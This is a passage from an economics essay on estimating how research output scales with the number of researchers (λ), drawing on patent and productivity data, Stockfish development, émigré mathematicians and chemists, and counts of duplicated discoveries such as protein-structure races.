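Averaging many estimates cancels errors that differ from one study to the next, but not errors that most of them share. Patent counts are an obvious source of shared error. A patent for a minor improvement to a hinge counts the same as one for a new class of drug, so a regression on patent numbers misses any change in their average importance. Suppose that doubling a country's researchers doubles the rate of progress, but each patent now covers an advance 50% larger than before. The number of patents rises by only a third, and an economist counting patents will estimate a λ of 0.42 when the true value is 1. The estimate will be too high if larger laboratories split each invention into more patents to keep competitors out.

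Changes in patent law add to the problem. If a government starts allowing software patents, the number of patents jumps even if programmers work exactly as before. Erdil and colleagues note that some economists also use patents to measure research effort. When a legal change raises the patent count without affecting technology, progress will seem not to respond to effort, and the estimate of λ will be very low.

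Total factor productivity (TFP) weights ideas by their effect on output, but economists can't observe it directly. They calculate it as the output that labour and capital don't explain, so it includes anything else that makes an economy more or less productive. A country that moves workers from badly run firms to well-run ones will show higher TFP without inventing anything. The choice of statistics can matter even more. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of annual TFP growth in China after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent and the other of roughly zero. The estimates differ largely because they use different figures for real output.

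Part of an increase in research spending can go to higher pay rather than more research. If researchers' pay rises by 20 per cent when a country doubles its spending, a true λ of 1 will be estimated as 0.74. In their 2020 study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb tried to avoid this by dividing US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college or graduate school, a proxy for researchers' pay. This removes the effect of rising wages but treats a graduate in 1949 as equivalent to a graduate in 2015, even though far more people now go to college.

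Ekerdt and Wu (2023), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this correction may not remove talent dilution. People choose occupations partly by what they are good at, so those with the most talent for research tend to enter first. As research expands, the new recruits are people who would have been nearly as useful in other occupations.

Suppose research ability has a Pareto tail with exponent a = 3, and the ablest people become researchers first. If a fraction p of the workforce does research, their combined ability is proportional to p^(1 − 1/a), or p^(2/3). Doubling the share of people in research therefore raises combined ability by a factor of only 1.59. An economist who measures research effort by the number of researchers would estimate λ at 0.67 even if there were no duplication. Likewise, an estimate of 0.5 would correspond to a true λ of 0.75.

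This talent dilution happens only when a larger share of the workforce goes into research. If the population doubles and that share stays the same, researchers' average ability doesn't fall. So the bias should be larger in post-war American data, where research grew much faster than the population, than in a comparison of large and small countries with similar research shares.

Some errors raise the estimate, such as leaving growth in equipment out of the regression. Funding also biases it upward because money tends to flow to fields where progress looks easy. An economist who sees high effort and fast progress together may then conclude that the effort caused the progress, when the prospect of easy progress attracted some of the effort.

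### Why steady growth conceals λ

Even perfect measurements would not reveal λ if research effort and technology both grew at constant rates. Every 1 per cent rise in A would then come with a fixed percentage rise in L, so the regression couldn't separate their effects on progress, and the data would determine only r.

According to Erdil and colleagues, US TFP grew by an average of 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort, as Bloom and his co-authors measured it, grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. That is equally consistent with a λ of 1 and a β of 3.65, a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.83, or a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.73.

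These pairs of values give the same results for the past and the distant future, but different results for the years after a sudden change. The table shows what each pair implies if the United States doubled its research effort overnight and effort then kept growing by 5.15 per cent a year.

| λ | β | TFP growth just after the doubling | TFP lead after ten years | Eventual TFP lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
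| 1 | 3.65 | 2.82% | 9.7% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.99% | 5.0% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.62% | 2.0% | 21% |

The eventual lead depends only on r, so it is the same in every row. A forecaster may need only r to predict the effects of a gradual expansion of research over many decades, but also needs λ to predict the effects of a sudden surge in AI research labour.

In principle, deviations from steady growth could distinguish the rows. If research effort were 20 per cent above its trend for a year, TFP would grow by 1.69 per cent with a λ of 1 and by 1.54 per cent with a λ of 0.5. But TFP growth ordinarily varies by much more than this difference of 0.15 percentage points. When TFP declined between 1976 and 1983, its growth was at least 1.41 points below average, more than nine times that difference.

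Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much information is lost when log A and log L are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, n observations are worth only about n(1 − ρ²) for estimating λ and β separately. In the American data, the correlation is 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations amount to an effective sample of about three. At that correlation, it would take some 1,300 years of data to provide as much information as 67 years could if effort and technology were uncorrelated.

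### The United States since 1948

Erdil and colleagues nevertheless tried to estimate both exponents from these data. They added random shocks to the idea production function, so that TFP could fall in some years, and looked for the parameter values that made the observed history most probable.

Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 2.9. The data are therefore compatible with severe duplication, no duplication or strong complementarity. They estimated β at 5.42, with a standard error of about 2.5. Their estimate of r is much more precise. When they repeated the estimation on 100 resampled versions of the data and set aside the few that gave a negative λ, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056.

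They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on progress. If λ were zero, random variation would still produce a relationship as strong as the one they found about 13 per cent of the time. They conclude that anyone who believes the growing research workforce drove American TFP must have other reasons for believing it. The effective sample is so small that failing to detect an effect is only weak evidence that there was none.

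Bloom and his co-authors avoided the problem by setting λ to 1, which makes research productivity the output of ideas per researcher. Any fall in it counts as ideas getting harder to find, whether the cause is harder problems or more duplication. Fixing λ also let them calculate β from data that could not have determined both exponents. Their central estimate of β for the US economy is about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32, close to the 0.27 that comes from dividing the growth rates.

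If λ is 0.5, β is about half as large, and crowding accounts for much of the decline that Bloom and his co-authors attribute to harder problems. Their best-known conclusion about the whole economy is that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. That figure is the same for any positive λ because it depends only on r. If λ were zero, however, steady growth would imply that β is also zero, and the expansion of the research workforce would not be evidence of how hard ideas are to find.

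Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the study's results depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and his co-authors assume that each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, which implies that research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show productivity rising by a factor of about 64,000.

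This objection applies to β much more than to λ. The number of transistors added in a year and the percentage increase measure the same progress, so if 10 per cent more researchers would have raised one by 5 per cent that year, they would have raised the other by 5 per cent too. The choice of measure affects estimates of λ only indirectly, because a regression that incorrectly models how difficulty changes over time may attribute part of the change to the number of researchers, which was also growing.

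### Chess and other software

Software can be better for estimating λ, because effort and progress don't always follow smooth trends. Erdil and colleagues studied the chess program Stockfish, which its developers have updated frequently since 2013. They converted gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, into gains in efficiency, treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing changes to the program.

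The estimated λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β was 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83. Doubling the number of tests would therefore speed up progress by about 31 per cent. A λ of zero was clearly rejected here, but not in the US data. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data and checked it against the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under this model as under one in which tests had no influence on progress, a real but modest improvement.

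The correlation between effort and technology was much weaker for Stockfish than for the US economy, so both exponents could be estimated. But this also made the simple method of calculating r, which divides the growth rate of technology by that of effort, unreliable. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the full estimate. The simple method works only after progress has settled into a steady relationship with effort. In the idea production function, the gap from that relationship closes at a rate of λn a year, which is 9 per cent for Stockfish. At that rate, about half of any initial gap would remain after eight years, and the data cover only about eleven.

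The figure of 0.39 is for tests, not programmers. Developers probably test their most promising changes first, so doubling the number of tests would add weaker candidates even if nobody repeated anyone else's work. Cause and effect could also run both ways, because people may contribute more testing when the program is improving quickly, as it did in 2020 after its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable to solve this problem but found no suitable one.

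For four other kinds of software, they had only a single estimate of the average speed of progress. They started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and used Bayesian inference to see how far that estimate narrowed the plausible range. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on each subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | λ: median (90% interval) | r: median (90% interval) |
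|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.31) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

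The medians are not evidence that complementarity outweighs duplication in software, because the analysis had only one observation per field and could not separate λ from β. Before using any data, it assumed a median λ of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.08 to 12.7. Fast progress then pointed to a high r (λ divided by β), which can come from a large λ or a small β. For SAT solvers, the analysis adjusted both, raising the median λ to 2.14 and lowering the median β to 0.65.

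Besiroglu and colleagues estimated much lower exponents for computer vision by comparing individual AI models. Their data cover about 150 models, published between 2012 and 2021, for identifying what an image shows or locating objects in it. They measured technology, A, by the odds that a model gives the right answer, so an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy raises A from 4 to 9. For each model, they estimated the computing used in training and inferred the skill of its team from the members' publications, citations and institutions.

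With both tasks combined and a control for the year-on-year trend, the exponent on the team's skill was between 0.21 and 0.27, depending on the length of the periods compared. The exponent on computing was between 0.13 and 0.14. With twelve-month periods, the two add up to about 0.4, so doubling both would produce about 1.3 times as much progress. Estimating the effect of computing separately avoids giving researchers credit for better hardware. But these exponents measure what a stronger team contributes to its own model. If two teams independently develop the same technique, both can look successful in these data, even though the field has gained only one technique. The exponents therefore don't measure duplication between teams, which any λ for the whole field would have to include.

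### Spreading research over more products

A different argument about λ comes from theories of why growth has not accelerated as populations have grown. Jones's explanation is that research gets harder, which corresponds to a β above zero. In many Schumpeterian growth models, where new versions of a product replace old ones, the explanation is a growing variety of goods. A larger economy has more researchers but also more kinds of product for them to improve, so the number working on each product stays about the same.

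In *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper, Philip Trammell points out that if the only thing holding back growth is that researchers are spread across too many products, restricting variety would speed it up. Under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to what it was in the early modern period would be worth as much as a one-off, roughly hundredfold rise in the level of income. Trammell takes this as a sign that growing variety is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

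The conclusion would not follow if returns to research diminished severely. Suppose an economy halves its range of products and moves the researchers to those that remain. Progress on the remaining products doubles if λ for research on each product is 1, but rises by only 15 per cent if λ is 0.2, so in the second case the economy gives up half its variety for little gain. Trammell considers such severely diminishing returns empirically questionable. He adds that they would almost rule out scale effects by themselves, leaving little for growing variety to explain.

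This conflicts with the average of about 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found, but it is not an independent measurement of λ. If returns to research on each product are as low as 0.2, the Schumpeterian models don't have the awkward implication. The argument is most persuasive to readers who already doubt that doubling the researchers on a product would speed up its improvement by only 15 per cent.

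## Natural experiments: what happens when researchers suddenly arrive or leave

Researchers can learn little about λ from national trends because research effort and technology have risen together for decades. Sometimes an outside event separates the two, as when a large group of researchers suddenly enters a field and effort jumps while the stock of ideas barely changes at first. Economists call such events natural experiments. They also help establish the direction of causation, because when a government collapses or expels its scientists, the number of researchers elsewhere changes for reasons unrelated to the prospects of their fields.

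Economists still need a comparison group. Suppose two fields each publish 100 papers a year, and refugees increase the number of researchers in one field by half. A few years later, that field publishes 130 papers a year and the other publishes 110. If both fields would have grown equally without the refugees, the refugees multiplied output by 130/110, or about 1.18, and λ is about 0.41. This estimate is wrong if the fields were already growing at different rates, or if the refugees push researchers from one field into the other.

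### Incumbents' output and total output

Many of these studies measure the output of incumbents, the researchers who were there before the change, whereas λ describes total output. These two measures can move in opposite directions. If all researchers are equally able, each one's output is proportional to L^(λ−1). When 10 newcomers join 100 incumbents and λ is 0.5, total output rises by 4.9 per cent while each researcher's output falls by 4.7 per cent. A fall in incumbents' output therefore shows only that λ is below 1. Total output would fall only if λ were negative.

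Even this assumes that everyone can keep working. If a university has 50 research posts and a newcomer takes one, an incumbent has to leave. The incumbents' combined output then falls by about a fiftieth, even though nobody has duplicated anyone's work and L hasn't changed.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studies an unusually clean natural experiment. For half a century, Soviet mathematicians had worked almost in isolation from the West. The authorities opened their letters and restricted their travel. After a political campaign in 1936 against Nikolai Luzin, who was accused of saving his main results for foreign journals, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely at home. The two countries came to specialise in different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet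 mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Few experts expected the isolation to end soon, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. They joined roughly 29,000 American mathematicians, raising the headcount by little more than 1 per cent. But they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with fewer than seven for the Americans, and they worked mostly in Soviet specialities. Their share of papers published in the United States reached about 12 per cent in the ten most Soviet fields but stayed below 4 per cent in the ten most American ones.

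Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared those with more and less overlap before and after 1992. Mathematicians with little overlap made a good comparison group because they faced less competition from the newcomers and had little to learn from them. Only 5 per cent of the references in the ten most American fields were to articles in Soviet-dominated fields.

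After 1992, an American whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But few Americans' work matched it that closely. The average correlation among American thesis advisers was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the same period.

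The most exposed quarter of mathematicians also wrote fewer highly cited papers, with the number in the top 5 or 10 per cent by citations falling by 15 to 20 per cent. Exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré produced about as many highly cited papers as before, but they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Mathematicians with perfect overlap were about 50 per cent more likely to stop publishing in any given year than those with none, and most of this effect was among people with less than ten years' experience.

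Contact also brought gains. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet colleague, Nicolai Reshetikhin, was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Contact can also prevent duplication. In early 1962 the American space agency announced that a satellite had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had already found it in 1959, and translated Soviet journals had since described it.

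To estimate how the influx affected total output, Borjas and Doran predicted how many papers the Americans would have published without it. For the 1990s, they extended career patterns from before 1992. For the longer period, they used data from all years and removed the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet research.

| Period | Predicted papers a year | Americans' actual papers | Émigrés' papers | Total minus prediction (standard error) |
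|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 (190) |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 (167) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The émigrés roughly replaced the papers that Americans no longer wrote.

If the émigrés' own papers measure the effort they added, effort rose by 3.9 per cent in the shorter period and 5.7 per cent in the longer one. A rough calculation then gives a λ of about −0.7 for the shorter period (95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 0.4) and 0.7 for the longer one (−0.1 to 1.4). The shock was too small, compared with the uncertainty in the predictions, to distinguish heavy duplication from none.

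There is also good reason to doubt that effort rose by this much. The number of doctoral-level mathematics faculty at PhD-granting universities grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990–91 and 1994–95, and at the highest-ranked departments it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal funding for university mathematics declined slightly in real terms during the decade. Harvard's president and its mathematics chair, Arthur Jaffe, asked 54 foundations to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all refused. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs had reached 12 per cent in 1991.

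When an American mathematician lost a post to an émigré and went to work on Wall Street, one mathematician replaced another, and the two had not been proving the same theorems. Such a replacement should change total output only by the difference in their abilities, whatever the value of λ, so the flat total is weak evidence for the stepping-on-toes effect.

Journal space creates a similar problem. If journals print a fixed number of papers, the number published can't rise however many theorems people prove, and an economist who uses it to measure ideas will estimate a λ near zero. Borjas and Doran looked for this effect by comparing countries. China received no émigrés and Japan only seven, but mathematicians there could still face Soviet competition for pages in international journals. Exposed mathematicians lost more output in countries that took in more émigrés. They also lost more where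 mathematicians published in internationally shared journals, although this result was clear for only two of the three measures of overlap. Among the ten largest countries, the two factors explained at least 74 per cent of the variation in these losses, but with only ten observations this is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests.

Citations are one possible measure of whether the published papers were better. Total citations were about 4 per cent above the prediction, with a standard error of 6 per cent. But readers' attention is also limited, so even a clear result would have been hard to interpret.

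### Refugee chemists and American patents

*German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found what looks like the opposite result. After Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the refugees' fields.

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants of Jewish descent, including university professors. It extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing the country in 1938. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts. Twenty-six of them found work in the United States.

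In the 2013 working version of the study, Moser and her co-authors identified 166 classes of technology in which chemists from German and Austrian universities held US patents. The refugees had patents in 60 of them, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. The researchers left out classes in which none of these chemists had patented, to avoid mistaking a general boom in German specialities for an effect of the refugees.

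They counted only patents by American inventors and excluded the refugees' own. The average rose from 149 patents a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the refugees' classes, and from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After allowing for differences between classes, such as the age of the technology, they attributed 75 extra patents per class per year to the refugees' arrival, which is the 31 per cent increase. The increase was 34 per cent when they gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

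The refugees might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 as an instrumental variable. The chemists had not chosen those fields with American prospects after 1933 in mind. This method gave an estimated increase of 71 per cent. Moser and colleagues suggest that the simpler estimate may be too low because anti-Semitism kept refugees out of some of the most promising fields. Du Pont, for instance, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. However, the estimates became much less precise when they allowed each class to follow its own trend from before 1933, and many of the effects for individual years were no longer statistically significant.

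The extra patents came from people new to the refugees' fields, not from incumbents. Among 210,410 Americans who had patented before 1933, those who worked more in these fields became slightly less likely than the others to patent afterwards. The fields gained 58 additional entrants per class per year, an increase of 35 per cent, and about three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with a refugee were especially active, with eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

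Moser and colleagues date a person's entry by their first patent in a class, so the rise in entrants and the rise in patents partly count the same events. This makes the two figures a poor basis for calculating λ, although increases of 35 per cent in people and 31 per cent in output would give about 0.90. Both figures leave out anyone who joined the field, repeated another inventor's work and got no patent, which is the duplication that λ is supposed to capture.

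The number of refugees can't serve as the increase in effort either. If 26 chemists had enlarged the relevant workforce by 1 per cent, a 31 per cent rise in output would imply a λ of 27. The refugees mainly brought knowledge that American inventors lacked. In the idea production function, this knowledge raises A, the stock of ideas available to American researchers, and the opportunities it created then attracted more effort. The timing supports this explanation, because the effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the average refugee was near or past retirement.

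### Why the mathematicians and the chemists seem to disagree

Neither study found a measurable gain for incumbents, but the two fields differed in whether anyone else could enter. A company that saw profits in a new branch of chemistry could hire more chemists, and the patent office did not limit the number of patents. American mathematics had a nearly fixed number of posts, so a newcomer usually displaced somebody.

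The newcomers also differed in how closely their expertise matched that of the people already there. Refugee chemists tended to enter fields in which American invention had been weak, so their knowledge was scarce, and American inventors moved into those fields too. The Soviet mathematicians did the most harm to Americans who already worked on the same subjects, and later research by Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from those subjects to avoid the competition.

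Research on recent immigration is divided as well. Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle compared American states and found that college-educated immigrants may encourage patenting by native-born Americans. William Kerr and William Lincoln compared cities and found no significant effect. Immigrants may choose places where invention is already growing, which would make their effect on patenting look larger than it is. Kerr and Lincoln addressed this by using changes in the national number of skilled-worker visas, which affect some cities more than others.

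A good test of λ would raise research effort and change little else. The newcomers would need to know roughly what the incumbents know, and there would need to be enough new posts and equipment for everyone to keep working. The mathematicians' case falls short because there were too few new posts, and the chemists' case because the newcomers brought so much new knowledge.

### The scientists left behind in Germany

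The dismissals of 1933 also allowed economists to study what happens when researchers leave. About 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Some departments lost more than half of their scientists while others in the same university lost none, as Onozuka notes in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (2012), a Japanese review of research on the episode. Economists could therefore use scientists in the departments that lost few or none as a comparison group.

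Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to estimate how the quality of a mathematics department's professors affected its doctoral students. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations. The dismissals did the most harm to students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

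These large effects concern how one generation of researchers trains the next. A dismissal in 1933 reduced the supply of able mathematicians in the 1940s and later, and so lowered effective research effort in those years. The students would have suffered just as much whether λ were 0.5 or 1, because λ describes what a given amount of effort produces at the time.

The professors who stayed are more relevant. If 18 per cent of the researchers in a field left and λ were 0.5, each of those who remained should produce about 10 per cent more, because fewer people would be duplicating one another's work. If λ were 1, their individual output should not change, and if complementarity outweighed duplication, it should fall. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938 and found no effect from losing departmental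 colleagues, even very good ones.

Waldinger's result shows that ordinary contact within a department did little for established professors' output. That rules out one source of complementarity, but it doesn't establish that λ is 1, because comparing departments can't measure duplication across a field. A physicist in Göttingen was at least as likely to duplicate the work of somebody in Copenhagen or Cambridge as that of a colleague next door. When a researcher was dismissed, everyone in the same speciality had less competition, wherever they worked, so a comparison between departments would miss the effect.

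An earlier version of the same paper reported that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, but not on their department. This finding deserves less weight because the published abstract omits it. It is plausible, though, because most of the dismissed scientists emigrated at once, and Onozuka notes that joint work between them and those who stayed almost ceased.

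Moser and colleagues summarise later research by Waldinger, which found large and lasting declines in the output of departments that had dismissed scientists. He traced these declines to the lower quality of the people the departments hired afterwards. Total output fell even though the incumbents' output held steady, so a study that looked only at incumbents would have missed the loss, just as a similar study of American mathematics would have missed the émigrés' papers.

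### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers also leave a field through premature death, which does not depend on politics or the state of the field. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly with the collaborators of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

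This is evidence of complementarity between particular people, but it can't be scaled up to a whole field. Suppose a field has the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary researchers, and the star was worth ten of them. The death then reduces effort by 1 per cent. If everyone's output fell by 5 per cent as a result, λ would have to be about 5, and doubling effort would multiply progress by more than 30, which nobody believes. The loss falls on a small group of people who had worked with somebody unusually able, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a field gains or loses researchers of average ability.

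It also leaves out the star's effect on everyone else. Borjas and Doran point to the study's own caveat that a full account would need to include the benefits the field received while the star was alive, and that no experiment could reveal those benefits.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen followed whole subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The star's collaborators published less than their counterparts in subfields whose stars were still living, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8 to 9 per cent more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

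The outsiders' response suggests that leading scientists, or the circles around them, had discouraged new approaches. An economist who followed only the collaborators would miss this and conclude that the death had harmed the subfield. Such discouragement is a form of stepping on toes, but it came from the standing of a few people. One more dominant figure might therefore increase it, even if a hundred more unknown researchers did not.

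### Tax changes and research by companies

Companies rarely gain or lose a large part of their research staff by accident, but governments do change the taxes on research. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen used these changes to study spillovers between American firms from 1981 to 2001. Federal and state tax credits made research cheaper for some firms than for others. When a credit leads one firm to do more research, a change in other firms' performance is more likely to come from that research than from a discovery that made the whole industry more promising.

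A firm's research can help another firm by producing knowledge it can use, and hurt it by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated these effects by measuring how close firms were in technology, based on the kinds of patents they held, and in the market, based on the products they sold. A maker of car chips and a maker of phone chips may use similar technology without competing for customers, so research by one should affect the other mostly through shared knowledge. If two firms sell similar products but use different technology, the effect should come mostly from competition.

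Research by firms working on similar technologies raised a firm's productivity and patenting, while research by its product rivals lowered its market value. The knowledge effect was much larger. An extra dollar of research raised society's annual output by about 55 cents, while the firm that paid for it gained about 21 cents, some of which it took from rivals. Rivals lose sales, but like the loss of a university post, this is not duplication, because it moves income between firms without reducing the number of ideas.

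Jones and Williams derived a λ of about 0.5 from a 30 per cent return to additional research. With a return of 55 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.96, which implies almost no net duplication. The calculation still assumes that all productivity growth comes from research, and it now also combines a return for one sample of companies with an average for American industry in a different period.

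The 55 per cent figure may also be too high for this purpose. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen measured neighbouring firms' research as a stock built up over many years, so part of the spillover comes from past discoveries, and the idea production function captures their effect in β. The figure also counts duplicate inventions by different firms as separate gains.

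## Counting duplicated discoveries

If researchers often repeat one another's work, some of the repeats should be visible. Counting them avoids the main problem with statistical estimates of λ, which is that research effort and technology usually grow together. But a count doesn't show how much researchers help each other.

A multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same finding or invention. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes such discoveries as often simultaneous, so some may be years apart. The timing matters because λ depends only on work done at the same time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each independently rediscovered them in 1900. Only the duplication between de Vries and Correns is relevant to λ.

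### From lists to rates

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Examples of multiple discovery include calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted patent applications at almost the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton later assembled 264 cases and argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would also have been multiple if rivals hadn't stopped work when they heard the news.

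Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the evidence, that these lists show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. 264 multiples would be most of a field's discoveries if it had produced 400, but a negligible share if it had produced 100,000. Historians also study famous discoveries more closely, so they are more likely to find a forgotten rival to Charles Darwin than to someone who wrote an obscure paper.

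Clancy's review covers several studies that do provide a rate. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Sixty-three per cent said somebody else had published their result first at least once in their career, and 16 per cent said this had happened more than once. It had already happened to 1.2 per cent of them on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished, and so estimates that a rival publishes first on about 2.5 per cent of projects.

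Painter and co-authors looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine published between 2007 and 2011. Most came from other fields, so a new term usually meant that somebody had seen a use for an idea from elsewhere. Researchers used 3,488 of the new terms again in a later year. Of these, 197, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in two or more papers in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks a true rate of 2 or 3 per cent is plausible.

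To find twin discoveries, Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. The papers in a pair tended to have similar texts and to appear at about the same time, often back to back in the same journal. The method requires each paper to have at least five citations, and at least three citing papers to be available in full. It also misses any pair in which one paper got nearly all the credit, so the collection is more useful for studying twin discoveries than for estimating how common they are.

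Estimates of duplication from patent records range from very low to fairly high. Until 2013 American law gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, so the patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same one. It decided 1,329 of these proceedings between 1998 and 2014, equivalent to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, about 14 per cent were later used to reject someone else's application as not new, but many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 8 per cent of patents completely block a later application within a decade, and some of the blocked applicants may have been copying.

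### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biology offers a much better count. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and measuring how they scatter x-rays. Before publishing a structure, they must deposit it in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until release, typically two to six months later. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either is public, neither can have copied the other. The archive also holds the slower team's structure even if no journal publishes it.

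Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find races that the teams often didn't know they were in. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of a pair of linked proteins on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited its own version a week later. The Irvine structure became public first, while the Leiden paper was still under review. The Leiden team noted in its paper that the two groups had found essentially the same arrangement.

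Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races from 1999 to 2017, involving 5 per cent of all projects. The losers made up about 3 per cent. The definition is fairly generous because it treats two proteins as the same if their amino acid chains are at least 50 per cent alike, but it is also strict because it excludes near ties.

Losing a race to publish reduces a paper's citations by less than scientists expect. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years and was about 20 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal. It still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in classic models of research races the winner takes everything. Losing affected newcomers' later careers more, and their subsequent work received 34 per cent fewer citations. The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein put the risk of losing a race between submission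 and publication at 27 per cent on average, and expected a loser to get 59 per cent fewer citations.

Rivalry also affects how well scientists do their work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) predicted how many citations each protein would attract from facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Teams finished proteins near the top of this ranking over two months faster than those near the bottom, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

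Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein made the same comparison for publicly funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins, with less emphasis on publishing first. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's importance in these groups, which suggests that racing was partly responsible for the decline in other groups. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed that competition was high expected to finish sooner and, in most fields, to make fewer checks. If extra researchers lead to more racing, the average discovery will be less reliable even when nobody duplicates work, and λ will be lower than a count of duplicates implies.

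### Converting a duplication rate into λ

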